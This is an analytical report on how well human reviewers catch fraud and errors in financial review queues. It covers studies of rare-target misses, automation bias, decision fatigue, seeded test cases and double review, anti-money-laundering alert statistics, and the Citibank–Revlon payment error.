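Professionals are affected as well. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, who slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in one session, they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because people may judge differently when they know they are in an experiment and no patient depends on the answer.

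In the experiment closest to fraud review, *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave each participant 300 e-mails in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Each participant at that rate saw only three attacks, so the results are more informative about the group than about any individual. They describe a "prevalence paradox", in which a better filter leaves fewer attacks for people to see and makes each remaining one more likely to get past them.

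A review queue can partly avoid this paradox because referring only suspicious payments raises the base rate, from 0.1% to 10% at the invented payment company, whereas deleting suspicious e-mails lowers it among the messages that people still read. But a particular type of fraud can still be very rare in the queue. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches in a game in which players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who catches stolen cards all day might similarly overlook the month's only bribe, though bribes may also be harder to recognise.

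### Reviewing 10,000 payments or 200

Because of this effect, reviewing fewer cases can catch almost as much fraud. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. A firm could have people review every payment, or have software refer 200 payments to them, including 8 of the frauds, and approve the rest. Assume that reviewers miss 30% of frauds when they see every payment, and 15% when they see only the referrals, of which 4% are fraudulent instead of 0.1%.

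- Reviewing everything catches 10 × 0.70 = 7 frauds.
- Reviewing the referrals catches 8 × 0.85 = 6.8 frauds, for 2% of the labour.

At a minute per payment, full review takes 167 hours a day and reviewing only the referrals takes a little over 3. Full review catches one extra fraud every five days, which takes about 817 extra hours of work. It also exposes far more honest customers to error. If reviewers wrongly refuse 1% of the honest payments they see, they turn away 100 customers a day under full review and 2 under referral.

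Both miss rates are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for payments at these base rates. The 0.1% base rate is well below those in the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues. If reviewers miss a share m₁ of fraud under full review and m₂ among the referrals, referral catches more fraud when 8(1 − m₂) > 10(1 − m₁).

| Miss rate under full review | Frauds caught | Miss rate at which referral catches the same number |
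|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | None: referral always catches fewer |
| 20% | 8 | 0% |
| 30% | 7 | 12.5% |
| 40% | 6 | 25% |
| 60% | 4 | 50% |

If the miss rate is 30% in both cases, referral catches only 5.6 frauds, so its good result depends on reviewers paying more attention when fraud is more common. The last row may be the most realistic, since the professional analysts in the previous section missed between half and three-quarters of the frauds in the review band.

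The software's catch rate is just as important. With the original miss rates, referral catches more fraud than full review if the 200 referred payments include more than 8.2 of the 10 frauds on average. Reviewers will not see the frauds that the software does not refer, which is another reason to check a random sample of automatic approvals.

### Less checking when the software is usually right

When software is usually right, its mistakes are rare, so it is hard to tell from ordinary records whether reviewers miss them because they are rare or because reviewers trust the software. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) separated the two in a flight simulation. Participants steered, managed fuel and watched an automated engine monitor. Those whose monitor had constant reliability noticed about a third of its failures, while those whose monitor alternated between high and low reliability noticed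 about four-fifths. When watching the monitor was their only task, people detected failures well in either case.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that this kind of complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. Both experts and beginners show it, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias either. The finding about competing tasks suggests that a reviewer at a payment firm who also answers customers' calls may check the software less than one who only reviews.

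A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the system went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the terms of the first section, this falls roughly between *assist* and *recommend*, well before the software acts alone. A firm therefore can't assume that reviewers stay alert just because they make the final decision.

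Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this literature to AI agents. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. They also cite Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, that people lose the skills needed to take over from a machine because the machine usually does the work. Theirs is a position paper based on other people's research, with no new experiment, so it gives no estimate of how quickly approval fatigue sets in.

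Reviewers can also trust the software too little, as the banking and human-resources professionals in the previous section did. A firm can tell which problem it has by planting test cases in which the displayed recommendation is wrong, in both directions.

### The previous decision

Reviewers can also make mistakes for reasons other than rarity, software or tiredness. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) analyses an experiment with loan officers from Indian commercial banks, who had ten years' experience on average. In each session, an officer approved or rejected six real past loan applications in random order. Because the order was random, an officer's decision on one file should not predict the decision on the next, once the officer's usual approval rate is taken into account.

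The officers were assigned at random to one of three pay schemes, in rupees per file:

| Pay scheme | Approve a good loan | Approve a bad loan | Reject | Change in chance of approval after an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | 20 | 0 | −8 points |
| Stronger | 20 | 0 | 10 | About −1 point, not significant |
| Strongest | 50 | −100 | 0 | About +1 point, not significant |

The last column comes from slides by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) on an earlier version of the paper, which used 7,640 decisions. Among officers who normally approved between 30% and 70% of loans, the drop was 23 points under flat pay and about 5 points under the other two schemes.

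Chen and colleagues estimate that the order of the files reversed 2.6% of all decisions under flat pay, and 9% of those made by the moderate officers. The share of decisions that change is 2a(1 − a)b, where a is the share of loans an officer approves and b is the gap between the two conditions. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.08, this also gives 2.6%. The payment company's reviewers approve 87.5% of the cases in their queue. If the same 8-point gap applied to them, the order of cases would change about 88 decisions a day.

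The most likely explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end. An officer who has just approved a loan expects the next one to be worse. Another possibility, which Chen and colleagues can't fully rule out, is that an average file looks worse after a good one.

The experiment's design could have produced the same pattern. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so the chance that the next loan was good was 60% after a good loan and 80% after a bad one. An officer who noticed this would have been right to alternate. But the officers had been told that the files came at random from a large pool, and those paid for accuracy, who had the most reason to use this dependence, alternated least.

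The same paper finds this tendency in US asylum judges and baseball umpires. The judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case, and the effect was larger when both applicants had the same nationality. The umpires were about 3.5 points less likely to call a strike after calling one if the pitch was close to the edge of the strike zone, but only 0.2 points less likely if the call was obvious. Cases in a review band are close calls by design, so reviewers may be especially prone to this error.

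The effect was weaker among loan officers who were older, more experienced or more educated, and among those who spent longer on the file. Paying reviewers for accuracy or giving them more time per case might therefore help. A firm can also measure the effect without knowing which decisions were right, by presenting some cases in random order and checking whether approvals are less common after an approval. In a queue sorted by risk, neighbouring cases resemble each other, which would hide the effect.

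### Seeded test cases and feedback

Airports have used seeded test cases for years. Their Threat Image Projection system adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that it is used mainly for training and monitoring. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take further training.

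Becker and colleagues tested whether seeding also helps people find the real targets. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. In one version, the researchers added 50 displays with a T to 250 ordinary ones and pointed out the T after each answer. The students then found significantly more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, but correct "absent" answers took about 8% longer with the added displays (3.0 seconds instead of 2.8).

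In the second experiment, the target could be a T or an O. When the seeded displays all contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. In a third experiment, which tracked eye movements, people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the seeded displays. Seeding last year's frauds may therefore help reviewers catch more frauds of the same types but not new ones. A firm would have to keep adding new types, and it can't seed a type it doesn't know about.

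Improving the catch rate also takes far more seeded cases than measuring it does. In the eye-tracking experiment, people saw 50 seeded displays for every 150 ordinary ones, and their catch rate on the ordinary displays rose from 68% to about 76%. At the same ratio, the payment company would add 1,667 cases a day and hire 20 more reviewers. An equal improvement would stop 38 more frauds a day, or about two per new reviewer, which is no better than lowering the referral threshold. The 58 seeded frauds a day proposed earlier for measuring the catch rate would add only 1% to the work, but they would probably not make reviewers more alert because they would raise the base rate only from 10% to 11%.

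Seeding can also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which Wolfe and others tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of displays in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase, but their task used Ts and Ls, which are easy to tell apart once a person looks at them. Fraud analysts wrongly refuse between 8% and 20% of honest payments, and a reviewer who comes to expect more fraud could easily refuse more. A firm that seeds frauds should also monitor its refusals of honest payments.

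Feedback alone is a less certain remedy. Mackworth found that telling observers how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline over time, while urging them to pay special attention had no effect. But Becker and colleagues conclude from a fourth experiment that seeded displays work because they make targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. And in Green and Chen's loan experiment, telling people the outcome after each answer made them less accurate. These results may differ because there is a right answer to whether a T was displayed, whereas a loan with a 20% risk can default even if approving it was sensible. Feedback on seeded cases should therefore point to the evidence the reviewer overlooked, such as a changed bank account, not just report the outcome.

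### Breaks and rotation

In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break or even a telephone call could restore performance. In another early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance. Results like these are the basis for rules that require a break every 20 to 30 minutes in airport screening and every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening.

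Workplace tests give these rules little support. In one airport study, some screeners worked for 20 minutes at a time and others for up to an hour, stopping earlier if they chose. Both groups detected the same share of projected threats. In English breast screening, experts recalled more women just after a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that in a programme screening 2 million women a year, the higher recall rate just after a break, compared with the rate at the 200th case, would mean 28,400 unnecessary recalls. They recommend uninterrupted sessions, with the experts choosing the length. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an older study of seven readers, also found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

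This is an argument only against forced breaks at short intervals. If payment reviewers behave like the mammogram readers, a firm that stops them every 20 minutes would refuse more honest customers without catching more fraud. The firm could test this by comparing how often reviewers refuse seeded honest payments before and after breaks.

Rotation between tasks has less direct evidence. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for people who oversee AI agents but don't test it. A related idea is to change the order of the cases. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the plan for the trial that produced the English data, points out that two readers who see the same cases in the same order will both be tired by the last ones. The researchers therefore had the second reader go through the cases in reverse. In the trial, which included more than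 a million women, this made no difference in short sessions, as one would expect if readers weren't getting worse during those sessions.

Mixing types of case might make reviewers less influenced by their previous decision, since the asylum judges were less influenced by theirs when consecutive applicants had different nationalities. The firm would have to weigh this benefit against the longer waits caused by putting quick checks and long investigations in one queue.

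### A second reviewer

In English breast screening, two experts examine each woman's mammograms separately, and a third expert or a panel usually decides if they disagree. Screening found 81% of the cancers that came to light within three years, though some of the others may have grown after screening. This figure doesn't show how much the second expert adds, because two experts examined every case.

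Becker and colleagues cite one laboratory experiment in which a second reader reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it did not help. A second reader may be about as useful as seeding, or inserting test cases. According to its full title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeding did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

The result depends heavily on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose that in the payment company's queue of 5,000 cases, every reviewer catches 80% of frauds, wrongly refuses 5% of honest payments and makes errors independently of the others.

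| Rule | Frauds stopped | Honest payments refused | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 400 | 225 | 5,000 |
| A second reviewer checks approvals and can refuse | 480 | 439 | 9,375 |
| A second reviewer checks refusals and can approve | 320 | 11 | 5,625 |
| Two reviewers, and a third if they disagree | 448 | 33 | 10,588 |

Checking only the approvals catches the most fraud but nearly doubles the number of honest customers refused. Checking only the refusals takes little work and protects honest customers, but lets 80 more frauds through. The version with a third reviewer catches more fraud and refuses fewer honest customers than a single reviewer, but takes slightly more than twice the work.

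Real reviewers' errors are correlated. Two people who see the same misleading summary will often make the same mistake, and a second reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved the payment may check it less carefully. If two reviewers always made the same mistakes, each of the four rules would stop 400 frauds and refuse 225 honest payments, and the extra reviews would be wasted. The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

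Double review also takes less labour after referral than before it. In the example with 10,000 payments, a second person could check every approval among the 200 referrals for less than 4% of the labour of full review. If that person caught only half of the frauds the first missed, the two would catch 7.4 of the 10, more than the 7 one person catches by reviewing everything.

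## What operating records show about reviewers at work

Most people in the experiments so far knew they were taking part in one. Operating records cover ordinary working days, and loan records sometimes include whether the customer later paid. But researchers using these records have to separate the effects of tiredness and workload from those of everything else that changes from hour to hour.

### Credit officers through the day

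A business struggling to repay a loan can ask the bank to restructure it by agreeing to easier terms. The bank then collects less than the original contract required, but probably more than if the business stops paying. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, analysed one month of these requests at a large bank.

The bank's log for March 2016 contained 95,041 requests. Software alone decided 68% of them, and people decided nearly all of the rest. Baer and Schnall excluded decisions by staff who only helped occasionally, leaving 26,501 by 30 full-time credit officers. These officers each handled an average of 46 requests a day, and together they approved 40%.

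Baer and Schnall expected tired officers to refuse more often, because refusal was the usual decision and took less thought. They fitted a logistic regression of this form:

log-odds of approval = risk factors of the loan + the officer's usual leniency + time of day

The risk factors include the amount, the size of the company, its credit rating and whether a payment was already overdue. For a typical request, the estimated chance of approval was 36.3% before 11:00. It then changed as follows:

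| Time of decision | Number of decisions | Change in chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00–11:59 | 3,629 | −3.1 points |
| 12:00–12:59 | 2,771 | −4.0 points |
| 13:00–13:59 | 2,064 | −4.2 points |
| 14:00–14:59 | 2,654 | −2.3 points |
| 15:00–15:59 | 3,231 | +0.2 points |
| 16:00–16:59 | 3,030 | −0.8 points |
| 17:00 or later | 3,367 | −3.8 points |

Officers usually took lunch some time between 13:00 and 15:00, so the pattern looks like tiredness before lunch, recovery after it and tiredness again in the evening.

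Baer and Schnall estimated the cost by calculating what would have happened if officers had decided every request as they did before 11:00. The officers would have approved 569 more requests, 32 more customers would have repaid, and the bank would have collected another $509,023 that month, or about $17,000 per officer.

The dollar figure is much less certain than the pattern. It depends on how much an approval raises the chance of repayment, which Baer and Schnall estimated by comparing approved and refused requests with similar recorded risk factors. Officers may approve customers who look reliable for reasons the log doesn't contain, and some of those customers would have repaid even if refused. The total comes to about $15,900 per extra repayment, while the median balance was $3,570, so large loans must account for much of it.

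The estimate also leaves out what the easier terms would have cost the bank. About 230 of the 569 customers repaid even after the bank refused their request, so approval would have given them a concession they did not need. If all the loans are the same size and the new terms cost the bank a share x of each one, approval gains the bank 32(1 − x) loans' worth of repayments and loses it 230x. The bank makes a net gain only if x is below 32/262, or about 12%.

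### What a time-of-day pattern can prove

A dip at midday is evidence of tiredness only if the cases and the people are otherwise the same as at nine. Baer and Schnall checked fairly well whether the cases were the same. A workflow system assigned the requests, so officers couldn't leave the hard ones until later. Repayment also hardly depended on the hour of the decision, which suggests that the midday requests weren't riskier.

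However, time of day is a poor measure of time worked. Officers started between 8:00 and 10:00, so at 11:30 one might have worked for an hour and a half and another for three and a half. The log doesn't record breaks either, so nobody knows whether the officers who recovered in the afternoon were the ones who had just eaten.

A lower approval rate also doesn't show that officers had become worse at judging requests, because they may only have become stricter. The previous section used d′ to separate the two. If officers were worse at telling good customers from bad ones at midday, the difference in repayment rates between approved and refused requests should shrink then. Baer and Schnall estimated one difference for the whole day (repayment rates were 53% and 39% before adjusting for risk), but a bank with the same records could estimate it for each hour.

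These questions matter because a better-known study was criticised over them. In 2011, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso published a study of Israeli parole boards. According to *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016), they found that the chance of a favourable ruling fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, and returned to 65% after a food break.

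Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and prison staff, and learned that the order of cases wasn't random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Putting them last could therefore lower the success rate from 35% to 15% even if the board wasn't tired, but it couldn't by itself produce a fall from 65% to zero.

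Glöckner's simulations suggest another cause. Favourable rulings took about two minutes longer than refusals. A judge with six minutes left before lunch has time for a five-minute refusal but not a seven-minute approval, so a judge who can guess roughly how long a case will take will postpone the approval. The last rulings before lunch will then be mostly refusals, even if the judge isn't tired. Glöckner concludes that the original study overestimated the effect, so there may still be a smaller one.

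Baer and Schnall looked for the same problem in their data. On average, approvals came 12.9 minutes after the officer's previous decision, and refusals came after 11.2 minutes. When they added this time to the regression, the midday dip hardly changed.

### Nurses at the end and the start of a shift

The most careful test of decision fatigue comes from outside finance. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied nurses at a Swedish telephone service who rate how urgently callers need care, on a scale from 0 to 4. They first explored 203,100 older judgements, then fixed their hypotheses and method before analysing 231,076 new calls. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, as the safe choice, and would fall back more often on their usual rating for that type of complaint.

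In the raw data, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls around 8:00, 19.3% around 18:00 and 21.1% around midnight. Andersson and colleagues gave this pattern little weight because people who call at midnight probably have different problems, and other clinics are closed then.

The study relied on two narrower comparisons. The first compared two groups of nurses answering calls from the same pool at the same time in the early afternoon. Nurses from the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those who had just arrived had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. The second compared calls just before and just after a break, in busy periods. The tests used between 2,779 and 9,648 calls each, far fewer than the headline figure.

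| Comparison | Odds of giving the usual rating | Urgency rating, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start of shift | 7% higher (6% lower to 20% higher) | 0.05 higher (0.00 to 0.10 higher) |
| Before a break against after it | 9% lower (23% lower to 6% higher) | 0.04 lower (0.10 lower to 0.02 higher) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. Andersson and colleagues report no evidence for decision fatigue. They conclude that in every test the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

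This ratio, called a Bayes factor, depends on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis is supposed to predict. Their analysis gave the possible effects a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, although the urgency scale only runs from 0 to 4. More than two-thirds of the effects it allowed for were therefore impossible, and a small real effect could count as evidence for no effect. For an estimate with standard error s, a ratio z of estimate to standard error, and an expected spread of effects τ, the factor in favour of no effect is approximately

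√(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + s²))

In the first urgency test, the estimate was 0.071 points and s was 0.038. With τ = 10, the formula gives 46 in favour of no fatigue effect, close to the paper's 43. With τ = 0.28, roughly the effect size the study was designed to detect, it gives only 1.3. If only effects in the predicted direction count, the result is about 1.4 in favour of fatigue, which is hardly evidence either way.

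The intervals are more informative than the Bayes factors. They rule out a large effect on these nurses but not a small one. The dip at the bank was also small. The odds of refusal rose by 21% at most, whereas the Swedish test was designed to detect a rise of 50%. A rise of 21% lies just outside the interval for the end-of-shift comparison and well outside the one for breaks. The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, especially since the nurses had software to guide their questions.

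Like time of day, the number of forecasts a stock analyst has issued that day is an imperfect measure of tiredness. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 386,924 forecasts, in which accuracy fell as an analyst issued more forecasts in a day. Analysts probably issue the most forecasts on days when many companies report results, so haste could explain the decline as well as tiredness does.

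### Loan officers on busy days

One of China's largest banks unintentionally came close to the random assignment of light and heavy days suggested earlier. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines 145,982 applications for personal and small-business loans between April 2013 and April 2014. A central program distributed them among 92 officers at headquarters, who could not choose their cases or change the loan terms. Each file contained a form of 10 to 20 pages, a credit report of about 10 pages and sometimes hundreds of pages of supporting documents. Officers spent a median of 18 minutes on each file and approved 34% of applications.

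The median officer decided 19 applications in a day. The number was 10 or fewer on the quietest tenth of days and 27 or more on the busiest tenth. Officers could raise their own daily count by refusing applications quickly, so Huang and colleagues also measured workload by the number of applications the program had assigned. In a further check, they counted only applications from provinces other than the applicant's. If many applications arrive from Province A, the officer has less time for an applicant from Province B, even though nothing about that applicant has changed.

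The form showed at a glance whether an applicant was a public employee, a local resident or a homeowner, and whether the applicant had regular pay and certificates of employment and income. Huang and colleagues used these facts to divide applicants into higher and lower status, in two ways that gave similar results. Between the quietest and the busiest days:

| | Lower-status applicants | Higher-status applicants |
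|---|---|---|
| Review time | Fell by 52–53% | Fell by 37–38% |
| Approval rate | Fell by 39–45% | No significant change |

Officers approved only 18% to 25% of lower-status applicants on average, so the fall was roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, about twice the largest dip during the credit officers' day. Workload may matter more than time of day, although the two banks handled different kinds of request.

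Huang and colleagues explain the result without tiredness. An officer can approve a file unread, refuse it unread, or read it at some cost in time and effort. They estimate that the bank earned about 5.35 on every 100 it lent if the customer repaid, and lost 60 if the customer defaulted. Approving unread makes money only if

(1 − p) × 5.35 > p × 60

where p is the share of similar customers who default, and this requires p to be below about 8%. To see what a busy day changes, suppose that reading a file always reveals whether the customer will repay. The costs of reading in this invented example are in the same units:

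| Share who would default | Reading costs 1 | Reading costs 2.5 | Reading costs 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Read | Read | Approve unread |
| 20% | Read | Read | Read |
| 60% | Read | Refuse unread | Refuse unread |

In the last group, the officer finds the 40% who would repay by reading, which is worth 0.4 × 5.35 = 2.14. Once reading costs more than that, the officer refuses everyone in the group, including those who would repay. In the group at the other end of the table, the officer stops looking for the few who would not repay. Bartolucci and Vivo's model of the busy reviewer gave a similar result. In both models a rest break wouldn't help, because the reviewer is short of time.

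The bank's records don't include defaults, so they can't show whether busy officers made worse loans. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) measures loan quality at a large US credit union. Loans that relied on soft information, which is what an officer learns about a borrower beyond the figures, turned out worse when officers were busy, before weekends, and around national holidays. A lender that values its officers' judgement has reason to give them time to use it, or to rely more on the figures when it can't give them that time.

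Distributing cases more evenly costs less than hiring. Huang and colleagues think their bank probably did worse because it gave some officers far more cases than others. Baer and Schnall's bank also assigned requests to individual officers, but colleagues picked up the excess. The Swedish nurses took calls from a shared queue. Evening out the load would at least stop an applicant's chances from depending on which officer the program chose. It would raise the overall approval rate only if busy days lower applicants' chances more than quiet days raise them. None of these records compares a shared queue with separate ones, so they don't test the advantage of pooling that the waiting-time formulas predict.

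### Pay and re-entered data

Officers may also approve too much. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied an experiment in which a bank paid some of its loan officers according to the volume they lent. These officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 24%. The increases in the number of loans and the default rate imply about 62% more bad loans (1.31 × 1.24 = 1.62).

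The recorded characteristics of the approved loans looked no riskier than before. The officers had given more weight to hard information, such as recorded financial figures, and apparently less to other things they knew about the borrower. A monthly report on credit scores would not have revealed the problem, and the bank would have discovered it only when customers stopped paying.

Taking the decision away from officers doesn't fully solve this. Berg and Puri (2013) examined a lender that based its loans on hard information alone, so officers had no formal power to override the result, but they were still paid by volume. When an application fell short of the cut-off, officers entered it again with different data, more often if it was close to the cut-off. When the lender changed the cut-off, the repeated attempts shifted to applications near the new one. Loans that had needed more attempts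 were also more likely to default.

Even random changes would get many weak applications through. If each new entry has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). An officer who knows which figures matter would need fewer entries.

An ordinary override log wouldn't include any of this, because the final decision agrees with the score. A lender should therefore store every version of the data an officer enters, with the score it produced, and compare default rates by number of attempts. The same applies when a payment reviewer can edit the reason for a transfer or the type of customer and then rerun the check.

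These studies don't rule out departing from a score. The lenders in Costello, Down and Mehta's experiment adjusted scores and had fewer late payments afterwards. Incentives may partly explain the difference, since a lender who bears the loss has little reason to raise a weak customer's score enough for approval.

### How many money-laundering alerts lead to a report

Compliance departments have more cases than loan departments and know less about the results. The best public count comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large US banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents them. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. They employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on this and related work.

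That comes to an average of 840,000 alerts per bank and about 1,100 per employee, or five per working day. The people who review alerts must handle more than five, because the 14,000 employees include staff with other duties.

Alerts go through several stages. According to Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020), a law firm's account of a notice from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, the Institute had found that banks reported 42% of the alerts they turned into full cases. Together with the survey, this gives a rough picture of what happened to every 1,000 alerts:

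- About 95 became cases.
- 40 led to a report.
- One or two led to a question from the police or another agency.

The last figure assumes that every bank had the median bank's follow-up rate, 4% of reports. One report can cover several alerts, so more than 40 of the alerts may have contributed to a report.

### Where the 95% comes from

Articles about compliance software often say that 90% or 95% of money-laundering alerts are false alarms, usually citing another source. Furst's guest post for the software vendor DataVisor, *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, attributes 90–95% to the accounting firm PwC. *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, from the vendor Sanction Scanner, attributes "more than 90%" to the consultancy McKinsey and 85–90% to Everest Group, but uses 90–95% in its worked example. The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem*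 takes 95% from Global Investigations Review, a legal journal. A third vendor, Facctum, calls 85–95% a "verified range" on the grounds that studies and regulators widely cite it.

A paper from the interbank network Swift gives a more cautious range of about 70–95% and puts the share of alerts that lead to a report at between 2% and 10%. It warns that such data are hard to collect.

The Institute's count suggests that the usual false-alarm figures are about right for large US banks, but that they depend on what counts as a false alarm. The rate was about 90% if a false alarm is an alert that didn't become a case, 96% if it is one that didn't lead to a report, and 99.8% if it is one that no agency followed up. A vendor can therefore choose a definition that makes the problem look larger or smaller. The choice matters because even a rise from 90% to 95% halves the share of alerts counted as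 useful.

None of these rates measures how many customers are innocent, because an analyst may close an alert on a real criminal and, as the Bank Policy Institute points out, a report is not a finding of guilt. Banks also have a reason to report too much. Greg Baer (2017), who is not the Baer who studied the credit officers, told Congress on behalf of the banking industry that compliance officers raise alerts and file reports defensively, in case a customer later turns out to be a criminal. A bank could lower its false-alarm rate by reporting more of the same alerts, without finding any more crime.

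Sanctions screening, which compares names with official lists, has an even lower rate of true matches. The median in the Institute's survey was 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million, and some banks found no true customer matches. It isn't clear whether this is a share of alerts or of everything screened. Either way, reviewers see so few true matches that a bank can hardly measure what share they catch unless it plants test cases in the queue.

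### Hours per report and minutes per alert

In 2020 FinCEN, a US Treasury bureau, counted 2,751,694 reports a year from 12,148 institutions and estimated that they took 5,462,026 hours of work, or 1.98 hours per report. A survey of 15 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute (2024) found 21.41 hours per report. The two figures measure different things, though banks have cited the difference as proof that the government underestimates their work.

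FinCEN's estimate covers only the last three of six stages, according to the software vendor Verafin (2020). It assumes about 20 minutes to decide whether a case needs a report, plus the time to write and file one. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* notes that the bureau left out reviewing alerts and turning them into cases because it said it lacked the data. The Institute divided all the working hours of the staff concerned by the number of reports, so its figure of 21 hours per report includes the time those staff spent on alerts they closed without reporting anything.

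The two can be roughly reconciled. If each report comes with 25 alerts, as in 2017, and takes 1.98 hours to decide on and file, the other 19.4 hours leave about 47 minutes per alert. This is slightly more than the 30 to 45 minutes for a first review that Sanction Scanner attributes to Everest Group, as it should be, since it also includes the longer investigations. The calculation combines different years and different groups of banks, so it can't distinguish 35 minutes from 50, but it suggests that most of the time spent per report goes to alerts that don't result in one.

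### Savings from software that prepares alerts

Vendors promise to reduce those 47 minutes. Sayari, which sells data on companies and their owners, claims 70% fewer false alarms, savings of 30–60%, and a fall in the time to resolve an alert from 20 hours to under two minutes. It names no bank alongside these figures. The figures are also for software that works out which person or company a name refers to before an analyst sees the alert, so they aren't evidence about summaries written by a language model.

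The figure of 20 hours per alert probably includes the time an alert spends waiting, or describes an unusually difficult kind of alert. If a typical alert took 20 hours of work, the 16 million alerts of 2017 would have taken 320 million hours, a year's work for about 180,000 full-time employees, and the banks had 14,000. If the figure includes waiting, a shorter queue could explain much of the improvement, and the analyst's work might have changed very little.

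A reduction in false alarms means little unless we know how many good alerts were lost with them. A bank could remove 70% of its false alarms by switching off most of its monitoring rules. If new software closes 670 of every 1,000 alerts, and only 1% of those would have led to a report, the bank still loses about 7 of the 40 reports that the 1,000 alerts would have produced, or one in six.

The bank can check this by giving a random sample of the closed alerts to analysts who don't know that the software has closed them. If none of n sampled alerts deserves a report, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of the closed alerts do. It would need a sample of 3,000 to show that the rate is below 0.1%, which is equivalent to less than 2% of all reports. At 47 minutes per alert, the check would take about 2,300 hours, while the software would save the average bank in the 2017 survey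 roughly 440,000 hours a year.

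## Cases in which human review failed

Operating records cover thousands of ordinary decisions but rarely show why a particular one went wrong. Court judgments and regulators' notices do, sometimes minute by minute. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody sues or fines a bank over a mistaken payment that a second employee stopped in time. Reviewers who missed one enormous error may have caught hundreds of others using the same screen. The cases below show how review can fail, but not which kind of failure is most common.

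### Three approvals for the Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It sent them almost $900 million, enough to repay the loan three years early, and nearly all of it was the bank's own money. According to the trial court's 2021 judgment, one contractor entered the payment, a second checked it, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval.

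The loan software had no simple way to pay only this interest. Staff had to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying everything, and then redirect the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. To redirect it, they had to fill in three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. The contractor filled in only the first, and all three people believed that was enough. The manager wrote in his approval that the principal was going to the internal account.

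The second and third approvals added no protection because all three people had the same wrong belief about the software. Each of them looked at the same entry and found what they expected.

Before releasing the payment, the software warned that money would leave the bank, but it didn't state the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the same warning would have appeared if everything had been correct. Bayes' rule shows how little such a warning is worth:

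odds of an error after the warning = odds before × P(warning | error) / P(warning | no error)

Both probabilities are 1 here, so the odds don't change. A line giving the total about to leave the bank would have shown $7.8 million for a correct entry and almost $900 million for this one.

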